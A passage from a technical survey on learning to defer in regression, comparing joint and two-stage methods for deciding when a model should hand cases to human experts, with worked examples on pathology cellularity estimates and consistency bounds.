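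$$\log J(\varnothing)-\log J(S_{\text{greedy}})\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\Big[\log J(\varnothing)-\log J(S^*)\Big].$$

Here $J(S)$ is the loss with the best $w$ for $S$, and $S^*$ is the best set. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the fraction is a third. If the best set cut the loss from 80 to 10, the greedy algorithm would be guaranteed only to reduce it to 40 or below. De and colleagues leave tighter bounds on $\alpha$, which could better explain how well the algorithm does in practice, to future work.

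The set $S$ covers only training cases. For a new case, the true value and the human error are unavailable, so De and colleagues train a separate classifier to predict from the input whether the case belongs with those in $S$. They try nearest neighbours, logistic regression and a small neural network. With nearest neighbours, the expected share of new cases that go to people equals the share in training if the new and training cases come from the same distribution.

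This last step can undo the benefit of choosing $S$ well, because the algorithm chooses $S$ using the true values, while the classifier has only the inputs. In the earlier example, half of the identical-looking patches have a cellularity of 30% and half 50%. Suppose that people make no errors and can take at most half the patches. The training loss reaches its minimum of zero when people take all the patches at 50% and the regressor predicts 30. On new patches, the classifier cannot distinguish the two kinds, so the regressor receives a mixture of both. It predicts 30 for all of them and has a mean squared error of 200, twice that of an ordinary regressor that predicts 40.

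Okati and colleagues extend the approach to any model that gradient descent can train. They repeatedly rank the training cases by the model's loss minus the human's, then train the model on the cases where this difference is lowest. They prove that each round lowers the overall loss. Their ranking also uses the true values, and they too fit a separate model afterwards to assign new cases. The procedure can get stuck. On the four patches, it hands the third to the human and refits the line to the others. The third still has the largest error, so the procedure never hands over the fourth instead.

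De and colleagues tested the greedy algorithm on about 25,000 tweets scored for hate speech and on three sets of about 400 eye images each, scored for signs of disease. One baseline fits ridge regression to all the cases, then defers to humans on those where the machine's error exceeds the human's by the most. The greedy algorithm had a lower error than this and the other baselines at most deferral rates. On synthetic data from an S-shaped curve, it assigned the nearly straight part to the regressor, as expected from the capacity argument. However, De and colleagues simulated the human scores for the eye images, and for the tweets they used the average of the same annotators' scores as the true value. The results are therefore better evidence about how to fit the regressor than about how much people would improve the predictions.

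One experiment also shows a risk of setting the limit $n$ too high. When the simulated experts were accurate on only some of the images, the error fell until the share of images sent to them roughly matched the share they were accurate on, and then rose. Under the conditions for the guarantee, the penalised loss falls with every case handed over, so the algorithm always hands over as many cases as $n$ allows. The user has to find the turning point separately, for example on held-out data.

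### A surrogate for one expert

The trouble with identical-looking patches disappears if the deferral rule is a function of the input from the start. Mao traces this approach to work by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri in 2016 on classification. They argued that a threshold on the predictor's confidence is generally not the best deferral rule unless the predictor is already the best possible classifier. Cheng and colleagues brought the approach to regression, with their deferral cost $c(x)$. Their $r$ gives each input a single real score, and the system answers if the score is positive and defers otherwise. The target loss is

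$$(h(x)-y)^2\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)>0\}+c(x)\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)\le 0\}.$$

Choosing between answering and deferring is a binary classification problem, with the label $+1$ for answering and $-1$ for deferring. The indicator next to the squared error equals 1 when $r$ gets a case with label $-1$ wrong, and the one next to the cost equals 1 when $r$ gets a case with label $+1$ wrong. Cheng and colleagues replace both with a binary surrogate loss $\ell$:

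$$\psi(h,r;x,y)=(h(x)-y)^2\,\ell(r(x),-1)+c(x)\,\ell(r(x),+1).$$

Take the logistic loss $\ell(r,z)=\ln(1+e^{-zr})$, and let $R$ be the regressor's conditional risk at some input. Averaged over the possible true values, the surrogate is

$$R\,\ln(1+e^{r})+c\,\ln(1+e^{-r}).$$

Its derivative is zero when $e^r=c/R$, so the best score is $r=\ln(c/R)$, which is positive exactly when the risk is below the cost. With a risk of 9 and a cost of 4, the score is $\ln(4/9)\approx-0.81$ and the system defers. With a risk of 1 and the same cost, the score is $\ln 4\approx1.39$ and the system answers.

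The score also affects the regressor, because the factor $\ln(1+e^r)$ multiplies the squared error and so weights each case in training. At the best score the weight is $\ln(1+c/R)$. This is about 0.37 for the deferred case, which has risk 9, and about 1.61 for the kept case, which has risk 1, so the kept case counts more than four times as much. The deferred case still has some influence on the regressor, whereas in the method of De and colleagues it has none. The hinge loss $\max(0,1-zr)$ separates the two cases more sharply, with best scores of $-1$ and $1$ that give weights of 0 and 2.

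Gradual weights can help the regressor recover from a bad start. On the four patches, with a cost of 20 and the line fitted to all of them, the logistic weights are 0.44, 1.17, 0.13 and 0.22, so the third patch again counts the least. Suppose $r$ can take any value on each patch, and training alternates between refitting the line with the current weights and updating the weights. After three rounds the fourth patch has the smallest weight, and the line eventually passes through the other three. The all-or-nothing alternation of Okati and colleagues gets stuck from the same starting point. Recovery is not guaranteed in general, because the surrogate is not convex in $h$ and $r$ together.

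### What the consistency results cover

Cheng and colleagues prove one consistency result for the regressor and one for the deferral rule. Both follow from splitting the conditional risk into variance and squared bias, which turns the averaged surrogate into

$$\Big[\sigma^2(x)+\big(h(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2\Big]\,\ell(r(x),-1)+c(x)\,\ell(r(x),+1).$$

If $\ell$ is always strictly positive, the squared bias has a positive weight at every input, so the best regressor is the conditional mean $\mu(x)$, whatever the deferral rule. With this regressor, the remaining problem is binary classification in which "answer" has weight $c(x)$ and "defer" has weight $\sigma^2(x)$. A classification-calibrated loss gives the score the sign of the label with the larger weight, so the system defers where the variance exceeds the cost, as the variance rule requires.

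The loss has to be strictly positive because a case gets no weight where the loss is zero, and the regressor can then return anything without changing the surrogate. With the hinge loss, this happens once the score is $-1$ or lower. For such losses, Cheng and colleagues give a weaker result, in which the regressor matches the conditional mean only on inputs that the system correctly keeps. That is enough for the deferral loss, which does not count the regressor's answers on deferred cases, but not for a hospital that also wants to show the pathologist the model's estimate on those cases.

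These results assume that $h$ can be any function, in which case the best regressor is the same with or without deferral, so they do not support the capacity argument. Joint training can improve the regressor only when its class does not contain the conditional mean. The weights matter then because fitting one case better means fitting another worse. Guarantees for restricted classes require the bounds discussed under "Which guarantees carry over from classification".

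### Slow-Start

Joint training can also fail during optimization, whatever the surrogate's minimum. A neural network's first predictions are poor. If it returns about 0 for a photograph of a 50-year-old, its squared error is 2,500, far above a deferral cost of 100. Early in training, the error exceeds the deferral cost for nearly every photograph, so the deferral rule learns to defer them all. The weights on the squared errors then shrink towards zero, and so do the regressor's gradients. The regressor stops improving, so deferring continues to give the lower loss and the deferral rule doesn't change.

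Strict positivity does not prevent this. With the logistic loss, the best score for the photograph is about $-3.2$ and the weight is 0.04. The sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{zr})$ is also strictly positive, but whenever the risk exceeds the cost, the surrogate keeps falling as the score goes to minus infinity, so the weight can get arbitrarily close to zero.

Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem with a schedule that they call Slow-Start. They train the regressor alone until it makes reasonable predictions, then train it together with the deferral rule. The regressor trains alone for 40 of 100 passes through the data on the face photographs, 50 of 300 on the BreastPathQ patches, and 200 of 1,000 on the smaller tabular datasets. The method begins much like two-stage training, with ordinary regression on all cases, but the regressor keeps learning after the deferral rule starts training and can still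 adapt to the cases that won't be deferred.

### Several experts

For several experts, Mao and colleagues derive a surrogate by first rewriting the deferral loss. With $a_0=L(h(x),y)$ as the predictor's loss and $a_j=c_j(x,y)$ as the cost of deferring to expert $j$, the deferral loss is $\sum_j a_j\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=j\}$. Classification surrogates replace error indicators of the form $\mathbb{1}\{r(x)\neq j\}$. Substituting $\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=j\}=1-\mathbb{1}\{r(x)\neq j\}$ directly puts a minus sign in front of every error, so minimising the result would mean making the surrogate losses as large as possible.

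The rewriting that works uses the fact that the system always picks exactly one option. Of the $n_e+1$ indicators $\mathbb{1}\{r(x)\neq k\}$, exactly $n_e$ therefore equal 1. Leaving out the indicator for option $j$, the others add up to $n_e$ if the system picks $j$ and to $n_e-1$ if it does not, which gives

$$\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=j\}=\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb{1}\{r(x)\neq k\}-(n_e-1).$$

Substituting this into the deferral loss and collecting the terms for each $k$ gives

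$$L_{\text{def}}=\sum_{k=0}^{n_e}\Big(\sum_{j\neq k}a_j\Big)\mathbb{1}\{r(x)\neq k\}-(n_e-1)\sum_{j=0}^{n_e}a_j.$$

The penalty for not choosing an option is now the total loss of all the other options, so it is largest for the option with the smallest loss. In the earlier example with a true cellularity of 60%, the losses were 100 for the predictor, 14 for pathologist A and 410 for pathologist B. The penalties are therefore 424 for not choosing the predictor, 510 for not choosing A and 114 for not choosing B. The last term subtracts 524, the sum of the three losses. If the system defers to A, the result is 424 + 114 − 524 = 14, which is A's loss.

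Mao and colleagues then replace each indicator with a multiclass surrogate loss $\ell(r,x,k)$, such as the logistic loss. They drop the part of the last term that contains only the experts' costs, because neither $h$ nor $r$ affects it. The result is

$$\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{n_e}c_j(x,y)\Big]\ell(r,x,0)+\sum_{j=1}^{n_e}\Big[L(h(x),y)+\sum_{k\neq j}c_k(x,y)\Big]\ell(r,x,j)-(n_e-1)L(h(x),y),$$

where the sum over $k$ covers only experts. The regressor's loss appears in two places, and its total weight is

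$$\sum_{j=1}^{n_e}\ell(r,x,j)-(n_e-1).$$

If this weight were negative, training would lower the surrogate by increasing the regressor's error. Mao and colleagues therefore require $\ell$ to be at least the zero-one loss $\mathbb{1}\{r(x)\neq j\}$. The system chooses at most one of the $n_e$ experts, so the sum is at least $n_e-1$ and the weight is at least zero. When the system answers for itself, it chooses no expert, and the weight is at least 1. The proof of their consistency bound uses both lower bounds on the weight.

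The logistic loss meets the requirement if the logarithm has base 2, because an option that does not score highest has a softmax share of at most one half, so its loss is at least 1. In ordinary classification the base makes no difference, since changing it only multiplies the loss by a constant. Here, a constant factor can change the sign of the weight on the regressor's loss. Suppose two experts have equal scores and the predictor's score is far lower. With half the natural-logarithm loss, each expert contributes $\tfrac12\ln2\approx0.35$, and the weight is 0.35 + 0.35 − 1 = −0.31.

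With one expert, the subtracted term disappears because $n_e-1=0$, and the surrogate becomes

$$c(x,y)\,\ell(r,x,0)+L(h(x),y)\,\ell(r,x,1).$$

This surrogate becomes that of Cheng and colleagues when $L$ is the squared error, the cost does not depend on $y$, and a single score replaces the two. Their surrogate needs no zero-one lower bound on $\ell$ because the weight on the regressor's loss involves no subtraction, so it is non-negative for any non-negative $\ell$.

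The general surrogate includes every expert's cost for every training case, so each expert has to answer every case. That is easy to arrange when the experts are other models, but if they are three pathologists, all three would have to read every patch in the training set. De and colleagues make a similar assumption for their single source of human answers.

Adding experts also weakens the reason for training jointly. At a given input, let $a_0$ now be the predictor's conditional risk and the other $a_j$ the experts' expected costs, and let $T$ be their total. With the logistic loss, the best softmax share for option $k$ is $(T-a_k)/(n_eT)$, which determines the weight on the regressor's loss. The table gives this weight for the two cases above, with risks of 9 and 1, when every expert costs 4. The system should defer the first case and keep the second.

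| Experts | Weight at risk 9 | Weight at risk 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 2.32 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 2.70 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.67 | 4.35 | 1.2 |

The kept case has more than four times the weight of the deferred one in the regressor's training when there is one expert, but only about a fifth more when there are three. With three experts, the regressor therefore trains almost as if it had to answer both cases. This happens because the logistic loss adds a penalty for every expert the system does not choose, and most of that penalty falls on the regressor's loss even when the system defers.

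A different multiclass loss can restore the contrast between cases to keep and cases to defer. If $\ell(r,x,k)$ is one minus the softmax share of option $k$, the weight on the regressor's loss equals the predictor's share, which training pushes towards 1 on cases to keep and towards 0 on cases to defer. This loss can fall below the zero-one loss, so the requirement of Mao and colleagues is sufficient but not necessary for a non-negative weight. However, their consistency bound does not cover this loss, and a weight that can shrink to zero brings back the failure that Slow-Start is meant to prevent.

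## Training the regressor first and the deferral rule second

The opposing view is that the regressor should learn from every case, including those that the system will later defer. Li and colleagues call this no-rejection learning. They find it counterintuitive to train on only part of the data, since more data normally gives a better model, and argue that a system should reject cases during prediction rather than training. Mao and colleagues add that retraining an existing regressor is often too expensive or too slow.

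To decide when to defer, Li and colleagues estimate the regressor's conditional risk and compare it with the deferral cost. Mao and colleagues train a classifier that picks the regressor or one of the experts, without estimating any risk.

### Estimating the variance from neighbours

Denis and colleagues had already used the risk-estimating approach in 2020. Their plug-in method puts estimates of the conditional mean and variance into the variance rule as if they were exact. In the nearest-neighbour version, the system finds the $k$ training cases whose inputs are closest to $x$, a set written $N_k(x)$, and computes

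$$\hat\mu(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i\in N_k(x)}y_i,\qquad \hat\sigma^2(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i\in N_k(x)}\big(y_i-\hat\mu(x_i)\big)^2.$$

Suppose the five nearest patches have cellularities of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50%, and the prediction for each is 40%. The estimated mean is 40% and the estimated variance is $(100+25+0+25+100)/5=50$. The system answers if the deferral cost is 60 and defers if it is 40. Other regression methods can replace nearest neighbours, with one regression fitted to the true values and a second to the squared residuals.

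The variance estimate is too low because each training case is its own nearest neighbour and pulls the prediction at that point towards its own value. If the mean and variance are constant nearby, the estimate is too low by a fraction $1/k$ on average, or 20% for five neighbours and 2% for fifty. This does not affect deferral at a fixed rate, because shrinking every estimate by the same factor leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. With a fixed cost, however, the system would defer too rarely. Nearest neighbours also give many inputs the same estimate, so for a fixed rate Denis and colleagues add a tiny random number to each estimate to break ties at the threshold.

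They also derive exactly how much a system loses by using a regressor $h$ and an imperfect rule instead of the ideal ones. For a threshold $\lambda$, the excess loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(X)-\mu(X))^2\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{system answers}\}\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[|\sigma^2(X)-\lambda|\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{decision differs from the ideal one}\}\big].$$

With a threshold of 100, answering a patch with variance 110 instead of deferring it adds 10 to the loss, while answering one with variance 250 adds 150. A bad variance estimate therefore increases the loss only if it puts an input on the wrong side of the threshold, and the increase is smaller when the true variance is close to the threshold.

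The method can need a lot of data. Suppose the mean and variance change gradually with $d$ input features, the inputs cover their region fairly evenly, and $k$ grows in proportion to $n^{2/(d+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled cases. With $N$ unlabelled cases for setting the threshold, and with $\delta=n^{-1/(d+2)}$, the expected excess loss is then at most of order

$$\delta^2+(\delta\log n)^{\alpha+1}+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}.$$

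The three terms come from estimating the mean, the variance and the threshold. The exponent $\alpha$ is larger when fewer inputs have a variance close to the threshold. With $\alpha=1$, the first two terms shrink at nearly the same rate. With eight features, the first term is $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as many labelled cases. The fish-toxicity dataset in the experiments has eight features and only 546 cases.

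The same procedure works for models that predict a distribution instead of one number. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, replace the variance with the expected continuous ranked probability score of the true conditional distribution. This score measures how far a predicted distribution is from the value that occurs. When the prediction is the true distribution, the expected score is half the average distance between two independent draws from that distribution. For a patch whose cellularity is equally likely to be 45% or 60%, it is 3.75 percentage points.

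### Why the regressor can ignore the deferral rule

Li and colleagues give a general condition, weak realizability, under which it is safe to train the regressor alone. The class of regressors must contain the conditional mean $\mu$, and the class of deferral rules must contain, for every regressor in use, the rule that defers exactly where that regressor's conditional risk exceeds the cost $c$. The condition is weak because it allows noise, whereas ordinary realizability would require a regressor and a rule with zero loss.

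Under this condition, the conditional mean is an optimal regressor for every deferral rule, including bad ones. Where a rule defers, the regressor's answer does not affect the loss, and where it answers, the conditional mean minimises the expected squared error. For any other regressor $h$ with the same rule $r$,

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(h,r)-\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(\mu,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[(h(X)-\mu(X))^2\,\mathbb{1}\{r\text{ answers}\}\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[(h(X)-\mu(X))^2\big].$$

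The right-hand side is the excess error in ordinary regression, so any method whose squared error converges to the lowest possible value also gives the lowest deferral loss that the rule allows.

The four patches that favoured joint training do not satisfy the condition, because no straight line passes through all of them. Supporters of two-stage training would keep the training method and change the model, for instance to a cubic curve, which can pass through all four. Li and colleagues make this argument about a classification example from Bansal and colleagues (2021) with 35 points. An ordinary linear classifier gets 24 points right, but it must hand 20 to a perfect human for the pair to get 34 right. A classifier trained with deferral in mind gets 21 right alone but needs to hand over only 15 to reach the same total. Li and colleagues say the conflict arises because a straight boundary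 that fits one region well fits another badly, and that a classifier with curved boundaries avoids it.

They add that neural networks have the capacity to satisfy weak realizability. But even when a class contains the conditional mean, training may not find it. For example, a cubic fitted to four noisy patches still passes through all four, so it fits the noise too. Weak realizability removes the error due to a restricted class, but not the error due to limited data.

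### Squared error as a surrogate

Li and colleagues also analyse regressors that do not match the conditional mean. They first remove the deferral rule from the problem by assuming the best possible one. Let $R_h(x)$ be the regressor's conditional risk. The best rule answers where this is at most $c$ and defers elsewhere, so the expected loss becomes

$$\tilde L(h)=\mathbb{E}\big[\min(R_h(X),\,c)\big].$$

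They call this the truncated loss. It depends only on the regressor, but it is hard to minimise because it is not convex. Where the risk is well above $c$, small improvements in the regressor don't change the loss, so gradient descent gets a zero gradient there.

Ordinary squared error has no such flat regions, and it is a surrogate for the truncated loss. With both minima taken over all functions, Li and colleagues prove that

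$$\tilde L(h)-\tilde L^*\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[(h(X)-Y)^2\big]-\min_{f}\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-Y)^2\big].$$

The proof compares the losses at each input. The regressor's risk exceeds the variance by its squared bias, and capping both the risk and the variance at $c$ cannot widen that gap. For the patch with variance 56.25, a predictor that answers 50% has a risk of 62.5, an excess of 6.25. The truncated loss has the same excess at a deferral cost of 100. The excess falls to 3.75 at a cost of 60, and to zero at a cost of 50, where the system should defer anyway.

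The inequality compares a regressor with the best of all functions, so it does not show that minimizing squared error gives the best regressor in a restricted class. Suppose the four patches represent four equally common kinds of patch without noise, the deferral cost is 20, and deferrals are unlimited. The least-squares line has a mean squared error of 67.5 and a truncated loss of 17.25. The line through the first three patches has a mean squared error of 225 but a truncated loss of 5. Both lines satisfy the inequality, but minimizing squared error selects the one with the higher truncated loss.

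The truncated loss assumes a perfect deferral rule. In practice, the system uses an estimate $\hat R(x)$ of the regressor's risk and answers when the estimate is at most the deferral cost $c$. A wrong decision adds $|R_h(x)-c|$ to the loss. The decision is wrong only when the estimate and the true risk are on opposite sides of $c$, so the added loss can't exceed the error in the estimate. For example, suppose the true risk is 62.5, the cost is 60 and the estimate is 55. The system answers when it should defer, which adds 2.5 to the loss, less than the estimate's error of 7.5.

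Combining the two steps gives the main theorem of Li and colleagues:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{def}}(h,\hat r)-\mathcal{E}^*_{\text{def}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(h(X)-\mu(X))^2\big]}_{\text{prediction error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[|\hat R(X)-R_h(X)|\big]}_{\text{calibration error}}.$$

The bound holds for every regressor, however it was trained, and its right-hand side does not contain $c$. It supports two-stage training because ordinary regression reduces the first term directly and a good risk estimate reduces the second. However, the first term counts errors on all inputs, including deferred ones, where the regressor's errors do not affect the deferral loss. A jointly trained regressor can therefore have a lower deferral loss but a worse guarantee. For example, the line through three patches has a lower deferral loss than the least-squares line, but its prediction error in this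 bound is 225, compared with 67.5 for the least-squares line.

### Estimating the regressor's risk

Li and colleagues leave the calibration error as a separate term because estimating the risk is itself a regression problem, for which many methods exist. They propose a simple one that works with any regressor:

1. Train the regressor on the training data by ordinary regression.
2. Compute its squared error $l_i$ on each of $m$ separate validation cases.
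3. For a new input $x$, average these errors, giving more weight to validation inputs $x_i$ that are similar to $x$:

$$\hat R(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^m k(x,x_i)\,l_i}{\sum_{i=1}^m k(x,x_i)}.$$

4. Answer if $\hat R(x)\le c$, and defer otherwise.

The kernel $k$ measures similarity. Li and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, which falls smoothly with distance, and choose its width using the validation data. Suppose three validation patches have squared errors of 16, 100 and 400 and carry 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the total weight. The estimated risk is $9.6+30+40=79.6$, so the system answers if the deferral cost is 100 and defers if it is 50.

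The validation cases must be separate from the training data because a regressor's errors are usually smaller on data it was trained on than on new data. A neural network that has memorised its training set has errors near zero there, and a rule based on those errors would hardly ever defer. Some models predict a variance along with each number, and *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the variance rule to that predicted variance. This method needs no validation errors, but it is optimal only if the predicted distribution is correct.

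In a variant, Li and colleagues train a logistic classifier to predict whether the squared error on a case will reach $c$. This can be unlikely even when the average squared error exceeds $c$. In the earlier example, the prediction is exact nine times in ten and otherwise 10 too high or too low. The average squared error is 10, so the system should defer at a cost of 5. But the squared error exceeds 5 only 10% of the time, so a classifier that defers when this probability is above one half would answer instead.

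For a fixed deferral rate, the estimated risk can serve as the score in the quantile procedure described earlier, with the quantile replacing $c$. That procedure comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds by ranking fresh cases, so it also needs inputs not used to train the regressor. The same split into prediction error and calibration error applies because the right-hand side of the theorem does not contain $c$.

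### When the expert's error varies

All of this assumes that deferring has a fixed cost. If the expert is better on some inputs than others, the system needs a second risk estimate. The kernel method can supply it: compute the expert's squared error on each validation case, average these errors with the same weights, and add the fee $\alpha$. The system then defers where

$$\hat R_h(x)>\hat R_g(x)+\alpha.$$

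With several experts, the deferral rule needs one estimate for each and chooses the option with the lowest total. The estimates must use only the input, because asking an expert for an answer already incurs the fee. Only the validation cases need expert answers, so a pathologist with time for 200 readings could do all of them on validation patches and none on the regressor's training set.

The proof of the theorem carries over, but the bound gains a third term, the average error of the expert's risk estimate. The bound can be pessimistic, because some of the errors cancel when both risk estimates use the same cases. Suppose the predictor gives 50% and the pathologist 52%. If the truth is 80%, their squared errors are 900 and 784. If it is 30%, they are 400 and 484. Each squared error changes by at least 300, but the difference between them changes by only 200, from 116 to −84, so the comparison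 is less noisy than either estimate.

Another option is to train a single model to predict the difference. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that do this for classification. Their target is 1 if only the model is right, −1 if only the expert is right and 0 otherwise. For regression, the target would be the difference in squared errors.

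### Choosing among frozen options

The best choice depends only on which option has the lowest expected loss, not on how large each loss is. Mao and colleagues therefore freeze the regressor and treat the choice between the regressor and the $n_e$ experts as a classification problem with $n_e+1$ classes.

If each case is labelled with the option that did best on it, a classifier trained on those labels can learn how often each option is best, but not by how much. For the earlier patch, whose true cellularity is equally likely to be 60% or 45%, pathologist A does best at 60% and the predictor does best at 45%. The labels are therefore evenly split, even though the predictor's expected loss is 62.5 and the expected loss of deferring to A is 96.5.

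Mao and colleagues avoid this by weighting the classification losses. With $a_0$ again the regressor's loss on a case and $a_j$ the cost of deferring to expert $j$, the two-stage surrogate is

$$L^h_\ell(r,x,y)=\sum_{k=0}^{n_e}\Big(\sum_{j\ne k}a_j\Big)\,\ell(r,x,k),$$

where $\ell$ is a multiclass loss such as the logistic loss. As in joint training, each option's weight is the summed cost of all the others, which favours the cheapest.

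Suppose the model's loss on an input is 4 and the two experts cost 1 and 6. Subtracting each cost from their sum, 11, gives weights of 7 for the model, 10 for the first expert and 5 for the second. If $\ell$ counts errors, the surrogate equals the total weight of the two options that the system doesn't choose. It is 15 if the system uses the model, 12 if it defers to the first expert and 17 if it defers to the second. Each number is the true cost plus 11, so minimising the surrogate minimises the cost. With the logistic loss, the best softmax shares are proportional to the weights, at 0.32, 0.45 and 0.23, so the system again defers to the first expert.

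When several cases look alike, their weights are averaged. For the patch with two possible true values, the average weights are 319 for the predictor, 285 for A and 159 for B, so the predictor correctly has the largest weight.

This surrogate is the joint one without the term $-(n_e-1)L(h(x),y)$, which is constant once the regressor is fixed. Freezing the regressor also removes the difficulty of a continuous output, because the second stage does not need a score for each possible answer. It uses only the loss of the regressor's answer, which is one known number per case, and selects from a finite set of options. The regression loss does not have to be smooth, because no gradient passes through it. The failure that Slow-Start is meant to prevent cannot occur, because the deferral rule does not affect the regressor's training.

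The frozen regressor acts as an expert with no consultation cost. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) formulates two-stage deferral this way, with the first-stage predictor in the set of experts. That predictor can be any program that returns an answer, including a commercial model whose parameters are secret.

Noise in the true values can still make the classification problem hard. Suppose noise adds 100 to every squared error, raising the costs from 4, 1 and 6 to 104, 101 and 106. The differences between the costs are the same, but the weights become 207, 210 and 205, and the best softmax shares are 0.333, 0.338 and 0.330. A small error in the fitted scores can now change the decision. The case also counts about 28 times as much in training as it would without the noise, because its weights add up to 622 instead of 22.

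One remedy is to subtract each case's smallest cost from all the costs for that case. This lowers the deferral loss by the same amount whichever option the system picks, so the best rule stays the same. The costs become 3, 0 and 5, and the shares become 0.31, 0.50 and 0.19. The surrogate of Mao and colleagues does not include this step. The step would not carry over directly to joint training, where the subtracted amount could depend on the regressor.

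### Recent post-hoc losses

Researchers also call two-stage methods post-hoc. Soen and colleagues took a different approach in May 2026, proposing density-ratio losses based on which inputs each model does well on. For a given model, they look for an ideal distribution of inputs, which minimizes the model's expected loss plus a penalty for departing from the real distribution. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplied by a constant $\gamma$, called the temperature. The solution multiplies the real probability of each input by a factor proportional to $e^{-R(x)/\gamma}$, where $R(x)$ is the model's conditional risk.

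The system has one such distribution for its own model and one for the expert. It defers where the ratio of the first to the second is low. Apart from a constant, this ratio is

$$e^{(R_g(x)-R_h(x))/\gamma},$$

so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to comparing the two risks with a fee. The risks are averages over the possible true values, however, and a dataset usually has only one true value per input. Soen and colleagues therefore apply the exponential to each case's loss and average afterwards. They train a score $s(x)$ by minimising

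$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{-\ell_h/\gamma}\,\lambda_{+}(s(X))+e^{-\ell_g/\gamma}\,\lambda_{-}(s(X))\Big].$$

Here $\ell_h$ and $\ell_g$ are the losses of the model and the expert on a case, and $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ are the parts of a binary classification loss for "answer" and "defer". Training is a weighted classification problem, as in the surrogate of Mao and colleagues, but each weight now depends on the option's own loss and lies between 0 and 1, so a single huge error cannot dominate training.

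Another advantage is that a user can change the fee or the deferral rate after training, because the fee affects only the threshold on the score. The surrogate of Mao and colleagues includes the fee in its weights, so each new fee requires a new deferral rule. The consistency results of Soen and colleagues cover only one fee and its matching threshold at a time, but their method also worked well in image-classification experiments when they varied the threshold.

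Soen and colleagues define these losses for a finite set of labels, so they do not yet cover real-valued outputs. One could put squared errors into the formula, but averaging after the exponential can reverse the decision. In the earlier example with four cases that look the same, the predictor's squared error is always 4, while the expert's is 0 three times and 25 once. The expert's average is 6.25, so the system should answer. With $\gamma=4$, the average weights are 0.37 for the predictor and 0.75 for the expert, so without a fee the system defers. With $\gamma=100$, they are 0.961 and 0.945, so the system answers, but the weights are so close that the correct decision is harder to learn.

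Soen and colleagues prove exact consistency only when the task loss is the zero-one loss, and even then a non-zero fee requires different temperatures for the model and the expert. Their bound for other losses contains an extra term that accounts for averaging after taking the exponential. This term vanishes if the loss is constant at each input, as when the true value has no noise, but that is rare in regression. The bound also contains the square root of $e^{B/\gamma}$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss. For squared errors in cellularity, $B$ is 10,000, so even with $\gamma=100$ this factor is $e^{50}$.

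There are still few post-hoc losses for regression. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) cites only the work of Mao and colleagues for regression in its overview of extensions to learning to defer. However, in *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning*, Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024) also handle tasks whose answer combines a label with a real number. They keep the predictor frozen and use a single deferral decision for both parts. They prove that their surrogate is Bayes-consistent and test it on object detection and electronic health records. In object detection, the model has to name an object and give the coordinates of a box around it, so the deferral cost combines a classification error with a regression error.

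## Correcting an expert's answer after paying for it

Single-stage and two-stage training both count the expert's uncorrected error in the cost of deferring. On a third view, this is the wrong cost to use when the answer is a number, because a system that has learned how an expert errs can adjust the answer before using it. Suppose a weather forecaster is always exactly 3 degrees too high. The squared error is 9, but subtracting 3 from every forecast brings it to zero. If the system's own model has a risk of 4 and the forecaster's fee is 1, using the forecast unchanged costs 9 + 1 = 10, so the system should answer for itself. If it can correct the forecast, asking costs only 1, so it should ask.

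Montreuil and colleagues develop this view in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (October 2026). They show that correction lowers the best attainable cost exactly when, for some expert, it removes more error than the gap between that expert's uncorrected cost and the cost of the lowest-cost option. The forecaster's uncorrected cost is 6 higher than the model's and correction removes 9, so the best attainable cost falls by 3.

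An expert with no overall bias can still make predictable errors. Take the earlier patches, whose true cellularity is 30% or 50% equally often, and the pathologist who is right 70% of the time. Using the pathologist's answers unchanged has a risk of 120, compared with 100 for the model, which always answers 40. When the pathologist says 50, the expected true value is $0.7\times50+0.3\times30=44$, and when the pathologist says 30, it is 36. Reporting 44 or 36 instead lowers the risk to 84, so asking is worthwhile at any fee below 16. This correction moves each answer 60% of the way towards the model's 40.

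In general, the best correction replaces the expert's answer $M$ with the conditional mean of the true value given $x$ and $M$. Its risk is the average variance that remains once $M$ is known, which is at most $\sigma^2(x)$. Asking the expert and applying this correction therefore never increases the expected squared error, so the fee is the only reason not to ask.

### Learning a correction from purchased answers

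The system does not know the best correction at the start and has to learn it from answers it has paid for. Montreuil and colleagues study an online version of the problem, in which cases arrive one at a time. Each round has four steps:

1. The system sees the input, its own model's prediction $h$, the available experts and their fees.
2. It either uses $h$ or chooses an expert and fixes a correction function $\Delta$.
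3. If it asks, it pays the fee, receives the answer $M$ and outputs $M+\Delta(M-h)$.
4. It learns the true value $Y$, whether or not it asked.

The system receives answers only from the experts it asks. It chooses the correction function before asking but applies it to the answer, so the output still depends on what the expert says. The theory also assumes that asking does not change the true value, just as a forecast does not change the weather.

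The correction is a cubic function of the disagreement $d=M-h$. Suppose the true value is never more than $R$ from the model's prediction, and no expert's answer is more than $D$ from it. Then

$$\Delta(d)=\frac{R+D}{\sqrt{1+3D^2}}\Big[a_0+a_1d+a_2D\,P_2(d/D)+a_3D\,P_3(d/D)\Big],\qquad \sum_k a_k^2\le1,$$

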